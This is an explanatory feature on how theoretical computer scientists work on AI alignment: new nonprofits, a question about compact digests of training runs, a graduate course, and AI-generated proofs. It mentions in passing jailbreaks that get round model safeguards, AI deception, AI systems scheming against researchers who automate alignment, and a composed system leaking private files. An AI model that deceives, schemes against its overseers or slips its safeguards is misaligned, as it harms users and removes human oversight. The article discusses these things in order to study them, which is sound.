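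They considered joining an AI company but decided against it. They think safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and that people who join to try something else get drawn into urgent work. If they find only obstacles, they also want to be free to say so loudly.

The plan has a drawback for the rest of the field, because experienced researchers who could found new groups are scarce and Resolution acknowledges that it may be recruiting them. It doesn't currently intend to hire researchers who still need substantial mentorship. All seven founders came from organisations that already worked on alignment. Resolution is now advertising for theorists, but until it hires some from outside the field, it will mostly have spent its money moving existing alignment researchers between employers.

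Cryptographers and people from other fields have founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit. It aims to define safety objectives precisely, work out which are achievable under stated assumptions and then build mechanisms that meet them. It also plans to study composition, meaning whether guarantees still hold when people combine systems.

Composition is a familiar problem in cryptography, and it also matters for AI. A model that can read private files but can't send messages may be harmless, and a tool that forwards whatever text it receives may be too. If the two are connected, they can leak the files.

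### How companies train models

None of this money has yet changed how companies build their most advanced models. Resolution says several nonprofits pursue theoretical alignment, but none has affected "how deep learning works at frontier scale". It calls the challenge of doing so within two or three years immense.

In October 2025, Aaronson described progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical and said that after several years he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could do. He offered what he called a collection of vignettes, problems on which a theorist's perspective had helped or plausibly could.

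Practice has changed in a few places where theorists worked inside companies. Developers widely use the preference training that Christiano helped to invent. OpenAI trained its o-series models with deliberative alignment, to which Barak contributed, and Google watermarks Gemini's text with a scheme much like Aaronson's. The watermark doesn't affect the model's objectives, although it draws on far more theory than the training methods, which contain very little. So far, theorists seem to have influenced the training of large models mostly by doing experiments.

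Two experiments from 2026 come closer to testing theory at scale. Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model with a version of debate, and Wang and colleagues used susceptibilities to reweight the training data of a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Aaronson and Resolution's founders could fairly answer that these were research trials. Neither shows that a company has changed how it trains models for release.

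Some people doubt that more theorists or more money would be enough. In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. In gustaf's record of the debate (*Transcript*, 2026), Yudkowsky said he expected the alignment of superintelligence to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". The two had agreed to show how much they disagreed by the height of a hand, and Irving raised his high. If Yudkowsky is right, a portfolio of research bets would not be enough to make superintelligence safe, however well Resolution manages it.

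### New problems for theorists

Alignment has more visibly affected what some theorists think about. For example, Neyman asked Aaronson whether a short record of a training run could be as useful as the complete one.

Aaronson restated the question without mentioning neural networks. Let x be a string of n² bits that stands for the training data and all the random choices made in training. An efficient program f turns x into a string f(x) of n bits, which stands for the trained model. If n is 1,000, x is a million bits long and f(x) is a thousand. Some facts about the model may be easy to compute from x but infeasible to compute from f(x) alone. Is there always an efficiently computable digest of x, no longer than a fixed multiple of n, that makes those facts easy to compute too?

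The model already determines all of these facts, so the question is only about computing time. Aaronson's possible counterexample, based on RSA, would fail against a large quantum computer. He posted the question on his blog, and readers began trying to improve on it.

Geoffroy Couteau suggested using fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Someone picks a secret key K and publishes it in encrypted form. The program f uses the encrypted key to compute a short, scrambled summary of the history x in encrypted form, and this serves as the model. The unencrypted summary would be a perfect digest, but nobody can get it from x without K unless they break the encryption, and some such encryption should withstand quantum computers.

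Aaronson liked the idea, but it requires somebody to choose K and keep it from everyone else, and he found it hard to see what would correspond to that in machine learning. A developer who recorded the whole training run would presumably have recorded how K was made. The RSA example avoids this difficulty because anyone can pick a suitable number at random without knowing its factors.

One of Aaronson's students had suggested making x the output of a pseudorandom function. This solves a different problem, but the question requires x to be a uniformly random string, and the output of a pseudorandom function is not one. As of December 2025, RSA was Aaronson's only example that met all the conditions.

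The exchange shows how a worry about interpretability can become ordinary theoretical work, with constructions, assumptions and objections. People could contribute without knowing anything about how language models work, but that also makes it easy to drift from the original purpose. Aaronson tried to return the work to that purpose when he objected to Couteau's construction.

Other alignment problems have also led to theoretical work. Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture led to Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem about activation functions, and the attempt to explain good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs led to Aaronson's paper with Lee and Li on sparse rules. An error in the theory of debate drew in three more theorists, who repaired the proof.

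Aaronson's group is still looking for questions like these, and he asked the researchers at UK AISI's conference to send him some. He was also recruiting doctoral students and offering two-year postdoctoral posts from autumn 2026. These cases show that some theorists now get problems and jobs from alignment, but a few papers and one university group are weak evidence about the direction of theoretical computer science as a whole.

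### A theorist's course

Barak's teaching shows that alignment has influenced him in turn. His graduate course in AI safety, *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025), required students to be proficient with proofs, probability and information theory, and to be able to program in Python and train a basic neural network.

They then mostly studied subjects other than theory, including jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), deception, companies' content policies, economic effects and military uses. None of the 13 scheduled sessions was devoted to complexity theory, learning theory or cryptography. Each lecture was to include an experiment that a group of students had run. The plan for the opening lecture's experiment was to train a model on the outputs of another model with a "good persona" and test whether the good behaviour carried over to other data.

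The guest lecturers included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and two safety nonprofits. Barak disclosed that he also worked for OpenAI and said he would count it a great success if graduates went into AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. A course like this may well bring mathematically trained students into alignment, but it mostly prepares them for experimental work, which fits the path Barak has taken.

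### Research that looks important

Theorists have an incentive to describe their work as relevant to alignment, now that alignment has money and public attention. Mostafa Touny's worry that theorists were shaping their research to look important is therefore reasonable, even if nobody is being dishonest. Touny added that following mere curiosity isn't always healthy, even more so in theoretical computer science than in pure mathematics. Aaronson had already pointed to the field's part in creating modern cryptography, and he found Touny's view of curiosity very hard to reconcile with the ethos that leads to good science.

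His other remarks suggest that he wants both to satisfy his curiosity and to be useful. When another reader suggested that alignment might be a lost cause, he said that he and his students were theorists who had decided to help understand AI, hoping it would make a difference in time. If it didn't, he wrote, "at least we'll go down having done some nice research", which is an honest motive but also the one Touny was worried about.

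Individual results are a better test of influence than researchers' motives. One sign of influence is that the application to alignment affects what counts as an answer. Aaronson's doubt about Couteau's construction is an example, because a cryptographer with no interest in AI would have had no reason to object to the hidden key.

The theorem about activation functions is currently more useful to theorists than to developers. It covers random networks that are exponentially wider than they are deep. If that meant doubling the width for each layer, a 30-layer network would need about a billion units in every layer, far more than in the networks companies train. The condition is there to make the proof possible. Aaronson is open about the result's limits, and developers may still find it useful.

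### When machines prove the theorems

When Resolution's founders argued in June 2026 that AI could speed up alignment theory, their best mathematical example was the recent refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. They also cited coding agents' rapid improvement since late 2025. The evidence is much stronger now. In October, as Fortnow reported on Computational Complexity, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and refuted the exponential time hypothesis. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The October results settled central questions in complexity theory, the field many alignment theorists come from.

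All of them answered questions that people had stated precisely many years earlier. Alignment has a few precisely stated questions, including the no-coincidence conjecture and Neyman's question about digests. They are natural targets for AI, and a yes or a no would be informative. An answer to the no-coincidence conjecture could help ARC judge whether to continue, without waiting for years of human work.

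Resolution also claims more generally that theory makes alignment research easier to automate. AI systems can produce far more ideas than people have time to examine, so it is hard to tell real progress from apparent progress. Proofs and experiments filter those ideas in different ways. The founders say that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even a rough proof is worth hundreds.

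Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good. If 90% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones pass experimental tests, 90 good and 180 bad ideas remain, so only a third are good. If researchers then attempt proofs, and 90% of the remaining good ideas and 10% of the remaining bad ones pass, 81 good and 18 bad ideas are left, so more than four in five are good.

The improvement depends on the filters making different mistakes. If the bad ideas survived the experiments because everyone used a faulty definition of honesty, the proofs would probably use that definition too. In the worst case, all 180 bad ideas would pass again, and fewer than one in three of the survivors would be good. Lean could confirm that every proof was correct without revealing the faulty definition.

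The founders themselves suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they accept that current models have much less judgement than the best human researchers about what to prove or test. They aren't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming against them. Language models make mistakes, and mistakes of research judgement are very hard to catch. The founders refer readers to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, for a detailed discussion of these worries.

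In a comment under Aaronson's post, a reader who barely followed Neyman's question described asking GPT-5 to explain it. The answer included a suggestion for building a counterexample. The reader couldn't tell whether the suggestion was profound, trivial or nonsense, and asked whether only a trained theorist could. Aaronson replied that he didn't fully understand it either, but he pointed out a likely flaw. The construction used standard hidden properties of the training history, whereas a counterexample needs properties that depend only on the finished model.

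GPT-5 is far weaker than the models that produced the October results, and a current model might not make the same mistake. But if a better model gave a convincing answer to a slightly different question, the reader would still have the same problem, because someone has to know what the question was for.

If AI can prove most well-stated theorems, theorists who mainly supply proofs become easier to replace, while those who can turn a vague worry about AI into the right definition become more valuable. Resolution plans to organise itself around people with that kind of judgement, and to collect data on how they work so that models can learn it. It compares this to putting successful professors in charge of larger laboratories. Most of the early automation it has in mind is more mundane, such as writing better prompts for coding agents and having one company's model check the work of another's.

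People have usually gained such judgement through long experience and close mentorship, often while proving minor results of the kind that AI can now produce. Resolution says healthy fields depend on contact between generations, and is asking for ideas for creating postdoc-like positions for younger researchers elsewhere. Aaronson's group and ARC's ten-week visits offer some of that training, but both are small.
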